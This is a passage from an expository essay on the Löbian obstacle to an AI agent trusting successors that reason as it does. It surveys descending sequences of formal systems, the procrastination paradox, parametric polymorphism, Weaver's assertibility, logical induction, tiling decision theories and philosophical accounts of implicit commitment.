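It remains to show that these systems are consistent. We argue in ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is then false, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and each earlier system adds the consistency of the one after it. ZFC proves that every system built up from PA in this way is consistent, including T₀. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or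 equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm it by calculation and conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. T₀ is therefore consistent. The others are too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. Each extra axiom is then true, so the systems are also sound.

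Strength can therefore keep falling along an endless sequence of sound systems, whereas Weaver's counter has to reach zero. But each system in this example proves only that the next one is consistent, which is much less than the advisors claim for each other. A system is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where P is decidable. Pakhomov and Walsh also prove that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

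This result doesn't require PA to prove the descent. The statement that each remaining system proves the next one 2-consistent has the form "for every system there is a proof". If a statement of this form is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, the two are consistent with each other, so we can add the statement to T₀ even if T₀ doesn't prove it.

Łełyk and Walsh collect results of this kind and extend them to sequences that no program can list, where the answer also depends on how one describes the sequence. For sequences that a program can list, the results are:

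| What each system proves about the next | Condition on the systems | Does an endless sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | All are sound | Yes |
| It is consistent | All are consistent, and PA proves the descent | No |
| It is 1-consistent | All are 1-consistent | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | All are 2-consistent | No |
| Its uniform reflection principle | All are consistent, but they may be unsound | Yes |

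The last row comes from a construction by Albert Visser in which the systems are consistent but prove some false statements. Sound systems are 2-consistent, and a system that proves the uniform reflection principle for another system also proves that the other system is 2-consistent. Fallenstein's guess is therefore correct if the advisors' systems are sound and each proves the uniform reflection principle for the one before it.

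### Objections to the parable

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that an endless line of advisors needs an infinitely large world, which causes other problems, such as total values that don't converge to a finite number. Fallenstein agrees that the real world is probably finite. But PA and set theory can describe infinite worlds, and a principle of trust that fails in those worlds can produce a contradiction in the formal system. A finite world would not protect an agent that reasons in PA*, because the agent can prove 0 = 1 without meeting any advisors.

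A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* is willing to accept the advisors' theorem because, if it were false, someone in an infinite history would surely have noticed. Another commenter replies that the advisors in the parable stand for fixed procedures, which cannot step outside their rules to question a result. The first commenter's argument would therefore apply to human mathematicians but not to the machines that the parable is about.

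Other commenters start from the fact that real provers make mistakes. One proposes giving each imported statement a probability, so that trust weakens with every link until someone needs the result badly enough to check it. This would stop an endless line from supporting anything, and it fits Fallenstein's demand for a quantity that decreases. But the agent would have to know roughly how many links the lemma had passed through, and the machine with the hidden number withholds that kind of information. The agent would also need some reason for its initial confidence in a machine that reasons as it does. Another commenter suggests that an ideal reasoner should doubt its own conclusions as much as those of an equally good reasoner. The agent would then treat its own proofs and the machine's alike, but this would still leave open how much doubt is right.

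The commenter who proposed probabilities also suggested that provers supply a proof on demand, perhaps every so many links, so that whoever received it could vouch for the result from then on. People already work much like this. In the parable, the listener's first request for a proof reveals that nobody has one. But supplying proofs on demand doesn't help with a theorem like G, whose proof in PA is too long for anyone to supply, while Weaver's counter can still handle it.

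Another proposal starts the line with an advisor who states only what some fixed system proves, and gives each later reasoner an axiom that the previous one is right. This lets reasoners accept theorems from earlier ones, and it is how PA₁ and PA₂ extend PA. The commenter who proposed it recognises that the workshop's problem is the reverse. An AI system that builds a successor has to trust a system that comes after it, and the successor may have to do the same for any number of further generations.

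## How can an agent rely on a successor that reasons as it does?

When an agent reads a lemma on a display, it still decides what to do with it. An agent that hands its work to a successor has to approve in advance every action the successor will take based on a proof, without knowing what those proofs will be. Weaver notes that forbidding the successor to act avoids the problem, since the successor then only proves theorems for the first agent. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing part of its code. The problem is much harder if the successor may act.

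### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on self-modifying AI describes an agent with a goal G and a formal system S. The agent takes an action only if S proves that taking it will achieve G. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it will achieve G. Writing c for "the successor takes action c", the natural argument, close to Weaver's version, is:

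1. If the agent builds the successor, the successor takes some action c.
2. The successor takes c only if S proves c → G.
3. So there is an action c that the successor takes and for which □_S(c → G).
4. Therefore c → G, and since the successor takes c, G.

The agent can prove the first three lines by studying the successor's program. To prove line 4, the agent needs the entry "if □_S(c → G), then c → G" for every action c the successor might take. The Löbian obstacle is that, by Löb's theorem, S proves such an entry only if it already proves c → G.

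The obstacle applies even to actions the agent knows to be disastrous. Suppose S proves that G fails if the successor takes c. If the successor took c anyway, S would also prove c → G, and S could prove by calculation that the successor's program takes c, so S would be inconsistent. The obvious way to show that the successor never takes c is therefore to show that S is consistent, which S cannot prove.

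The agent could prove in advance that each possible action achieves G, but then it would have no use for a more capable successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to cover cases where one agent cannot predict what the other will do. In such cases, trust has to rest on general properties of the successor. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), likewise ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

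### Successors that get weaker

The argument works if the successor uses a weaker system that S certifies. An agent that reasons in PA₃ can approve a successor that reasons in PA₂, because PA₃ has the reflection principle for PA₂ among its axioms. That successor can approve one that reasons in PA₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. If there are infinitely many possible actions, each stage needs the uniform form of the reflection principle.

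Each generation can prove fewer theorems than the last, even though it may be faster and more ingenious. The agent in PA₃ can act on a claim that depends on the consistency of PA, but its third successor cannot. Starting with a stronger system allows more generations. However, by the earlier results on descending sequences, the sequence of successors must end if the systems are sound and each proves the uniform reflection principle for the next.

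If the systems may be unsound, the line can be endless. One example, known as Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff, resembles the sequence that Fallenstein and Christiano built from ZFC. System Tₙ consists of PA and the axioms

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ holds.

If ZFC is consistent, each system certifies the next, for the same reason as in that sequence. All of them contain PA, so none is weaker than PA.

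The price of this construction is known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose a line of agents should press a button once, at any time. Agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will. Tₙ can then reason as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some later agent will.
2. In the second case, the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁ implies that some later agent will press it.
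3. Either way, some agent after agent n presses the button.

So agent n does not press the button. The same holds for every n, so nobody ever presses it, and every system in the sequence has proved a false statement. The agents pass along a task that nobody does, much as the advisors in the parable passed along a theorem that nobody had proved. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

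An online list of open problems, also called *Vingean Reflection*, mentions a modified construction, the consistency waterfall, that avoids the delay. If each system proves only that the next is consistent, as in Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence, all the systems can be sound. Agents that reason in sound systems never put off a task because of a false proof. But consistency alone does not justify trusting existence claims such as "someone will press the button".

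### A system with an unspecified number

Parametric polymorphism lets every generation reason in the same system. Add to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms do not specify. Call the new system P. Besides the axioms of PA, it has for each statement φ the axiom

if κ > 0 and P proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Again, the agent needs the uniform version if there are infinitely many possible actions. P refers to its own proofs, as the inconsistent system PA* did, but its axioms assert the conclusions of those proofs only for a smaller value of κ.

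Suppose the goal is to avoid accidents. An agent at step t takes an action only if P proves that the action will cause no accident up to step t + κ. Its successor takes over at step t + 1 and needs a proof that covers the time up to step t + 1 + κ. The first agent can approve the successor:

1. The successor will take some action c, and P proves that c will cause no accident up to step t + 1 + κ.
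2. If κ > 0, the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1. So c will cause no accident up to step t + 1 + (κ − 1), which is t + κ.
3. If κ = 0, the agent needs to show only that building the successor causes no accident at step t, which it can check directly.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end.

P is sound in a strong sense, since its theorems hold for every value of κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because their condition κ > 0 is false. So every theorem of P holds for κ = 0. If κ = 1, the axioms state that every theorem holds for κ = 0, which the previous step established. The same reasoning covers κ = 2, 3 and so on. Someone who accepts this argument can conclude that the agents avoid accidents for any number of steps.

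The agents themselves cannot conclude this. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ in the axiom gives "if κ > 0, then P is consistent", so by Gödel's theorem P does not prove κ > 0. An agent therefore cannot prove that its guarantee extends beyond the current step. This limitation also prevents endless delay. If an agent's successor has proved that someone will press the button, the agent can conclude only that someone will press it if κ > 0, which is not enough to let the agent put off the task.

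### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver replaces the missing notion of truth with a weaker one. He calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and adds a symbol for this to the language. Write Wφ for "φ is assertible". The main rules are:

- φ → Wφ. Weaver calls this capture.
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
- If every instance φ(n) is assertible, so is "for every n, φ(n)".

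He leaves out Wφ → φ, which he calls release. Adopting it would mean affirming every justification at once, including any that relied on release itself. He also uses the logic of Heyting arithmetic for statements that contain W, so "Wφ or not Wφ" is not an axiom.

A version of the liar sentence shows why these omissions matter. Let L amount to "L is not assertible". If L is true, it is not assertible, but capture implies that it is, so L must be false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so since L is false, it would not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops at "L is false".

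Weaver adds these rules to PA, or to any sound extension of it, together with an axiom that all the axioms so far are assertible. Call the result PA_W. It proves

if PA_W proves φ, then φ is assertible.

The proof is the soundness argument for PA with "assertible" in place of "true". All the other axioms are assertible by the added axiom, which is itself assertible by capture. Modus ponens preserves assertibility by the second rule above. Tarski's theorem doesn't block this argument, because without release, W is not a definition of truth.

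Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that WA licenses any action that A licenses. An agent at the display that reasons in PA_W, as the machine does, can go from □A to WA, and from WA and A → Safe to W(Safe). It can also act on "A or □A", which the rule that counts the □s could not handle, because A implies WA by capture and □A implies WA by the theorem above. If the agent proves that every instance φ(n) is provable, it may act as though it had proved φ(n) for all n.

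If PA is sound, PA_W proves no false arithmetical statement. It also does not prove that such a statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. This guarantee again depends on the soundness of the starting system, not just its consistency. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but unsound, and if we start with it, the enlarged system proves W(0 = 1), which would license any action.

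To handle successors, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and an axiom for each i stating that κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. No natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, since they would decrease forever. But any finite set of the axioms can be satisfied, and every proof uses only finitely many, so the axioms do not create a contradiction. Agent i takes an action only if it proves that the action leads to G with κᵢ copies of W in front. When agent 2 acts, it has a proof that its action leads to G with κ₂ copies. Agent 1 can prove that this result is assertible, which adds one more W and gives κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ copies, the number agent 1 requires.

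All the agents reason in the same system, and their standards are effectively the same because the constants have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem has any standard solution. Yet his derivation allows each agent to do nothing except activate the next one, whatever G is. If they all do this, nobody achieves G, so his solution doesn't prevent endless delay either.

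### Reflection inside a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They started from a formal description of higher-order logic written in HOL4 itself, which builds on earlier work by Harrison. There are therefore two copies of the logic, an outer one that HOL4 uses and an inner one that the outer one describes. They aimed to show, for a given φ, that if φ is provable in the inner logic, then φ holds in the outer logic.

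The first step is a theorem that the inner logic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true in every model. A model is an interpretation of the logic's symbols as sets that makes its axioms true. But the outer logic cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own logic consistent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions Kumar's earlier result that if higher-order logic has a model of set theory, it also has a model of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar derive the model of set theory from a simpler assumption. This assumption is meant to have the same content as one that set theorists have long studied, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that it exists.

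Truth in the model still has to agree with truth outside it. In the model, a number is a set, and the function "add one" is a set of pairs. Fallenstein and Kumar define a map that sends each object outside the model to a corresponding set, with different objects going to different sets. For the expression "x + 1", their program proves that the model assigns it the set corresponding to its value outside the model. The program builds the proof for a longer expression from proofs for its parts. Once it has done this for φ, the reflection principle for φ follows from the soundness theorem and the correspondence.

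The HOL4 kernel checks all these steps, so the large-cardinal assumption is the only new thing to take on trust. However, the assumption is available only in the outer logic. An agent that reasons there could approve a successor restricted to the inner logic, but that successor could not approve its own successor in the same way. To allow repeated steps, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and use it to implement model polymorphism. This is a technique for verifying that a system always satisfies some safety property, even if it can replace itself, including the part that does the replacing. The implementation shows that a machine can carry out this kind of reasoning in full detail, though it still needs stronger assumptions.

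### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe a rational agent by general axioms about what it knows or believes, without mentioning proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most common of these descriptions meet the same obstacle. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ". A standard logic of belief assumes that the agent

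- believes every theorem of the logic,
- believes ψ if it believes φ and φ → ψ,
- believes that it believes whatever it believes, and
- never believes a contradiction.

The first three assumptions correspond to the derivability conditions for PA. If the agent can also consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs, Löb's derivation works for B. Let ⊥ be a contradiction:

1. Not B⊥, by the last assumption.
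2. B⊥ → ⊥, which follows from line 1 by logic.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), because the agent believes every theorem.
4. B⊥, by Löb's theorem for B. This contradicts line 1.

The standard logic of knowledge fails more directly, because it has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent knows every statement. One could block the derivation by excluding sentences about the agent's own knowledge or belief, but Ahrenbach objects that people can reason about such sentences. He also does not want to give up the axiom, and thinks that doing so would need a robust philosophical defence.

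Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that combine knowledge and belief. If a logic allows self-referential sentences, includes the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and keeps the first two assumptions, it must give up the third, that the agent knows that it knows whatever it knows. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA cannot give up the third assumption, because for that agent it is Internal checking, which PA proves. The weaker logics therefore describe a different kind of agent and do not show how one that relies on formal proofs could trust its successor.

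Löb's theorem can also help agents rely on each other. Ahrenbach cites work on programs that use it to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Take two copies of a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other copy cooperates. Since the copies behave alike, the statement C, "the program cooperates", is equivalent to □C. C is therefore a case of Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it and both copies cooperate, without either having to assume that PA is sound.

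### Can the belief in soundness stay outside the logic?

One essayist notes that people use formal proofs without first proving their logic sound, and concludes that the Löbian obstacle is not a real problem. On this view, every agent that uses a logic L already believes that L is sound, or it would have no reason to act on its own proofs. This belief is about how L's symbols relate to the world, so it lies outside L, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Because the belief covers proofs in L from any source, an agent can delegate proofs to a more powerful assistant and accept the results.

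A critic replied that the logic and the belief together form a new system, L′. An agent with this belief trusts others that use L, but it still cannot trust a copy of itself, because the copy shares the belief, acts on it, and so uses L′. If the belief were "L together with this belief is sound", it would cover L′ but, like PA*, would lead to a contradiction. The critic also asked what the agent would do differently, since the original derivation still applies if it reasons as before.

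The essayist answered that an assistant's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces only valid proofs in L. This is right for an assistant that only proves theorems, and the agent at the display could use such a belief to accept A. But a successor that shares the belief will also act on claims that L does not prove, and the first agent has to approve those actions too. The critic's objection therefore holds for successors, which are the case the obstacle is about.

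### Trust in degrees

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that assigns probabilities can trust itself partly, rather than completely or not at all. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can know its own probabilities almost exactly. Their language has a symbol for the probabilities the agent assigns, including those it assigns to statements about that symbol. They proved that there is an assignment under which the agent is certain that the probability of a statement φ lies strictly between a and b whenever it does.

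To see why "almost exactly" matters, let L be the sentence "the agent gives L a probability below 1/2". If the agent gave L less than 1/2, it would be certain of this, and so would give L probability 1. If it gave L more than 1/2, it would be certain that L is false, and so would give L probability 0. So it gives L exactly 1/2, but it is uncertain whether its probability is exactly 1/2 or a tiny amount less. This uncertainty prevents a contradiction, because an agent certain that it gave L exactly 1/2 would also be certain that L is false. The result shows only that such probabilities exist, and no program could calculate them.

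Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is a procedure that a program can run, though extremely slowly. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it sees more proofs. Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets these prices so that no trading strategy that can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

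The self-trust theorem for logical inductors concerns what the inductor believes today, on day n, about its probabilities on a later day m. For a threshold p, it states roughly that

Pₙ(φ is true and Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p · Pₙ(Pₘ(φ) > p),

up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose the inductor is 80 per cent sure that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9. It must then give at least about 0.72, which is 0.9 × 0.8, to the claim that this will happen and φ is true. In other words, if it assumes that its later self will be at least 90 per cent confident in φ, it is already about 90 per cent confident itself. In the exact theorem, φ, p and m can change with n as long as a fast program generates them, and later probabilities just above p count only in part. This smoothing prevents the kind of trouble that L would cause.

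The inductor does not need to know how its later self will reach its conclusions, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But the theorem guarantees trust only in the limit and does not specify a day by which the error will be small. It covers later stages of the same procedure but not a successor with a new design. It also concerns beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to approve the successor's actions.

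In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study reasoning in which later arguments can overturn a conclusion. For example, a random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. The same argument suggests that there are infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, but this conclusion is overturned by the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic estimator would take a claim and a set of such arguments and return a best guess. Löb's derivation uses conclusions that are final once proved, so it does not carry over directly to guesses that later arguments can change. However, Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all the properties they ask for, so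 nobody can yet test whether one could trust itself.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A design "tiles" if agents of that design trust their later selves in this way. The definition also applies to a person deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is, or to an AI system that leaves people free to modify it.

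Ordinary ways of maximising expected utility do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates its beliefs sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to modify itself so that it would pay on heads.

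Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by evaluating actions with the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy, which gives an action for every possible observation. A theorem shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, an assumption called fairness. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, and under fairness the two are equally good.

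Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes every decision in a single calculation, which no realistic agent could do, so the agent has no later decision to trust. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing its other responses, and this can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it cannot remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is its best choice now, and it would do better to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

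One theorem for UDT 1.0 simply assumes that such coordination problems do not arise. Demski and colleagues criticise their own assumption as bold and unjustifiable, since the agent then trusts itself only because it assumes its decisions are good. Their main theorem tries to derive trust from what the agent knows about its decision procedure. It allows only self-modifications that fix the response to one other observation. The argument compares such a modification with the agent's ordinary options:

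1. Modifying itself is worth the same as merely appearing to do so and then giving the fixed response anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response to the other observation.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves its other self to calculate that response. Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax, "argmax" being the operation that selects the best option.
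4. The agent is certain that the response its other self judges best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair. This rules out problems like the one with the two buttons.
5. The agent knows that its other self will choose whatever it judges best. So the agent can take its own best ordinary action and leave the other choice alone.

The agent doesn't need to predict which response its other self will choose, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But the assumption in step 3 provides much of what the reflection principle provided for the logical agent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations without showing that one agent can hold them all consistently. Christiano and colleagues'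 2013 framework might supply them, but no program could implement it.

Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, which handles some of this reasoning about oneself. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. They conjecture that further conditions on how the inductor's beliefs fit together would make a version of UDT 1.0 tile, but they have not proved it.

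## What justifies relying on a system that cannot prove itself sound?

If an agent may trust only what it has verified, it must verify its verifier before using it, which requires a second verifier that must also be verified first. The sequence might go on forever, as with PA₁, PA₂ and the later systems, each of which certifies the one before. It might loop back, so that a system certifies itself, but PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Otherwise it stops at something the agent relies on without proof. Anyone who uses a formal system relies on something in this way, and philosophers disagree about what could justify doing so.

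### Following a rule and believing that it is good

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a similar regress inside a single step of reasoning. Achilles has two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both premises but not Z. It asks Achilles to add a premise, C, that if the first two premises are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes C down. The tortoise accepts C too, but asks why it must now accept Z. Achilles needs another premise, D, that if the first two premises and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written down more than a thousand steps, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

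The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is something a reasoner follows, and no list of premises can replace it. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something. A proof checker likewise applies modus ponens without requiring a line that states the rule is valid.

An agent doesn't have to prove Peano arithmetic sound before reasoning in it, because it would already need rules of inference to apply the result. But the same argument would justify bad rules as well as good ones. Someone who regularly makes the invalid inference from "ψ" and "if φ, then ψ" to "φ" also follows a rule without relying on a premise that the rule is sound.

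The dialogue is also of little help to the agent in front of the display. The tortoise's extra premises are truths of logic, so they don't add to what Achilles can derive, but the entry the agent needs, "if □A, then A", may be unprovable in PA.

### What does accepting PA commit one to?

Feferman wrote in 1991 that reflection principles generate larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". On this view, anyone who accepts PA is already committed to its soundness, although PA does not prove it. It would be odd to accept every axiom of PA while suspecting that they lead to something false. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes a stronger version of the thesis, in which a person who accepts PA is obliged to accept its reflection principle, from a weaker one, in which the person is only entitled to accept it.

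One defence uses the standard soundness argument, which starts from the claim that PA's axioms are true. But that argument needs a theory of truth. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that someone who accepts both PA and the theory of truth is committed to the reflection principle explicitly, because the two together prove it. He replaces truth with mathematical certainty, which he defines as having no mathematical grounds for doubt. A philosophical worry about whether numbers exist does not count as such a ground, but the error rate of a probabilistic primality test does. Suppose someone is certain of a system's axioms:

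1. It is certain that if φ has a proof from the axioms, then φ holds if the axioms do.
2. By rearranging line 1, it is certain that if the axioms hold, then φ holds if it has a proof.
3. It is certain that the axioms hold.
4. Certainty carries over from "ψ" and "if ψ, then θ" to "θ". So it is certain that if φ has a proof, φ holds.

The same argument applies to the enlarged system, so someone who is certain of PA can also be certain of PA₁, PA₂ and so on. Brauer concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that a particular list of axioms that a program can generate yields exactly the statements that are mathematically certain. If someone could, the consistency of those axioms would also be certain, but the axioms would not prove it.

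However, line 1 already assumes that logic is sound. If a system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem proved the conditional in line 1, it would also prove "if φ has a proof, then φ", since it proves its own axioms. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that only if it proves φ. Someone who accepts line 1 therefore relies on something the system does not prove, which may be reasonable but goes beyond accepting the axioms.

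Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai took a different approach in 2022. They set two conditions on commitment, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* reviews:

- If a fast calculation turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same statement in another, and a weak arithmetic proves this, then accepting the second system brings all the commitments of the first.
- If a weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

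For each number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". Adding all these statements to PA as axioms yields no new theorems, and a fast calculation turns the new system's proofs into PA proofs. By the first condition, anyone who accepts PA therefore has the new system's commitments. By the second condition, these include "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is the entry "if □φ, then φ".

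The second condition matters most, because it allows a step that PA itself cannot take, from all the instances to the general law. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, illustrates the risk. His example adds a new property P to a system of arithmetic, with the axioms "some number lacks P", "0 has P", "1 has P" and so on. If the original system is consistent, so is the extended one, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms. Yet the second condition would commit anyone who accepted the extended system to "every number has P", which contradicts the first axiom. One can reply that nobody should accept these axioms, since they are not true of the natural numbers, but then the condition is safe only for someone who has already chosen a good system.

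### Can one accept a system and nothing more?

Walter Dean argued in 2014 that some coherent reasons for accepting a system do not extend beyond it. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism. A finitist accepts only what can be built up step by step from finite sequences, and Tait argued that this justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. Nicolai and Piazza (2019) explain in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* that a commitment to reflection would be a problem for the finitist, because adding the uniform reflection principle to an even weaker arithmetic already gives Peano arithmetic's full induction, which the finitist does not accept.

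Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that people can perceive directly from their grasp of the natural numbers. To see that PA is consistent, one also needs the concept of a proof in PA.

Brauer replies that Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but cannot grasp the system as a whole, because that requires a general concept of function. His argument covers only systems that a person accepts under a single description. He concedes more to Isaacson, granting that a very clever animal might reason with PA's axioms without having the concept of a proof, and that it would not be committed to the reflection principle. Anyone who has the concept would be committed to it. The agent at the display has already proved □A, so it has the concept and is committed to the principle.

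Nicolai and Piazza divide commitment into two parts. The fixed part, which they call the semantic core, includes the claim that the system's axioms are true. The rest depends on a person's reasons for accepting the system and may or may not include reflection principles. The core proves no new arithmetical statements, so Isaacson can accept it without giving up his view of PA. For the same reason, it gives the agent no statement of the form "if □A, then A" that PA did not already prove.

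Cezary Cieśliński uses a concept of believability instead. Its axioms make every theorem of the system believable and let believability pass from premises to conclusions, much as Weaver's axioms do for assertibility. Głowacki and Łełyk conclude from their formal results that this theory explains implicit commitment better than its main competitors do. But they also argue that it fails to establish one of the claims it was meant to support, that the concept of truth carries little epistemic weight.

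Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people who accept a system quickly add a theory of truth or a structure that the system describes, piece together an informal soundness argument, and then forget what they added. He also gives an example in which repeated reflection leads to inconsistency. It starts with PA plus a concept of truth that obeys the usual clauses, such as "not φ" being true exactly when φ is not, even if φ itself contains the word "true". This system is consistent and proves no arithmetical statement that PA doesn't. One then adds the axiom that everything the system proves is true, then the same axiom for the enlarged system, and so on. Every arithmetical statement proved at a finite stage is true. But combining all the finite stages and adding the axiom once more produces an inconsistent system.

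Halbach admits that one could call the starting system unreasonable, although he sees no clear standard for saying so. His example doesn't show that trusting PA is a mistake, because the ordinary reflection principles cannot make PA inconsistent if PA is sound. It does show that an agent cannot infer that repeatedly endorsing a system is safe from the fact that the system has worked well so far.

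Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that using a theory as an instrument brings some commitments, but weaker ones than believing it. An agent might use PA in this way for claims that depend only on PA's consistency. To use A to show that an action is safe, however, it would have to believe A.

### Relying on a presupposition without evidence

Someone who concedes that there is no argument for PA's soundness from within PA may still think it reasonable to rely on PA. Crispin Wright defended this kind of reliance in his contribution to Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*. A presupposition of a project, in his sense, is something one cannot doubt without doubting that the project is worthwhile or that one is able to carry it out. A person is entitled to trust it if

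- there is no sufficient reason to think it false, and
- any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The consistency of PA seems to meet these conditions for trust. A proof in set theory assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gentzen's proof assumes that every descending sequence in his infinite ordering ends. This regress of assumptions, which was a problem for the strict agent, is one of the conditions here.

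Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, applies this idea to reflection principles. He begins with a remark by Tyler Burge, who thought that people know arithmetic to be consistent even though no proof adds much to their grounds for believing it. Horsten holds that people can acquire a warranted belief in consistency without justifying it by a proof. Halbach responds that he would not accept this in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam, partly because logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down the rules of their systems.

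Brauer raises a different doubt, about whether successful reasoning strictly requires consistency. A system may be inconsistent even though every proof of a contradiction in it is too long for anyone to write. Reasoning in such a system could still be reliable in practice.

The main worry is that entitlement permits too much. Until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, Gottlob Frege had no sufficient reason to think that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent, and he could hardly have defended them from anything more secure. Wright's conditions therefore entitled him to rely on inconsistent axioms. A defender can accept this, because an entitlement is a right to go ahead until a reason for doubt appears. That works fairly well for mathematicians, who can withdraw a theorem, but an agent that approves all its successor's actions in advance may have no opportunity to withdraw its approval.

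A related objection is that if a presupposition may be false, that risk should pass to everything that depends on it. Philosophers call this the leaching problem, and Wright responded to it in *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (2014).

### Treating every proof as fallible

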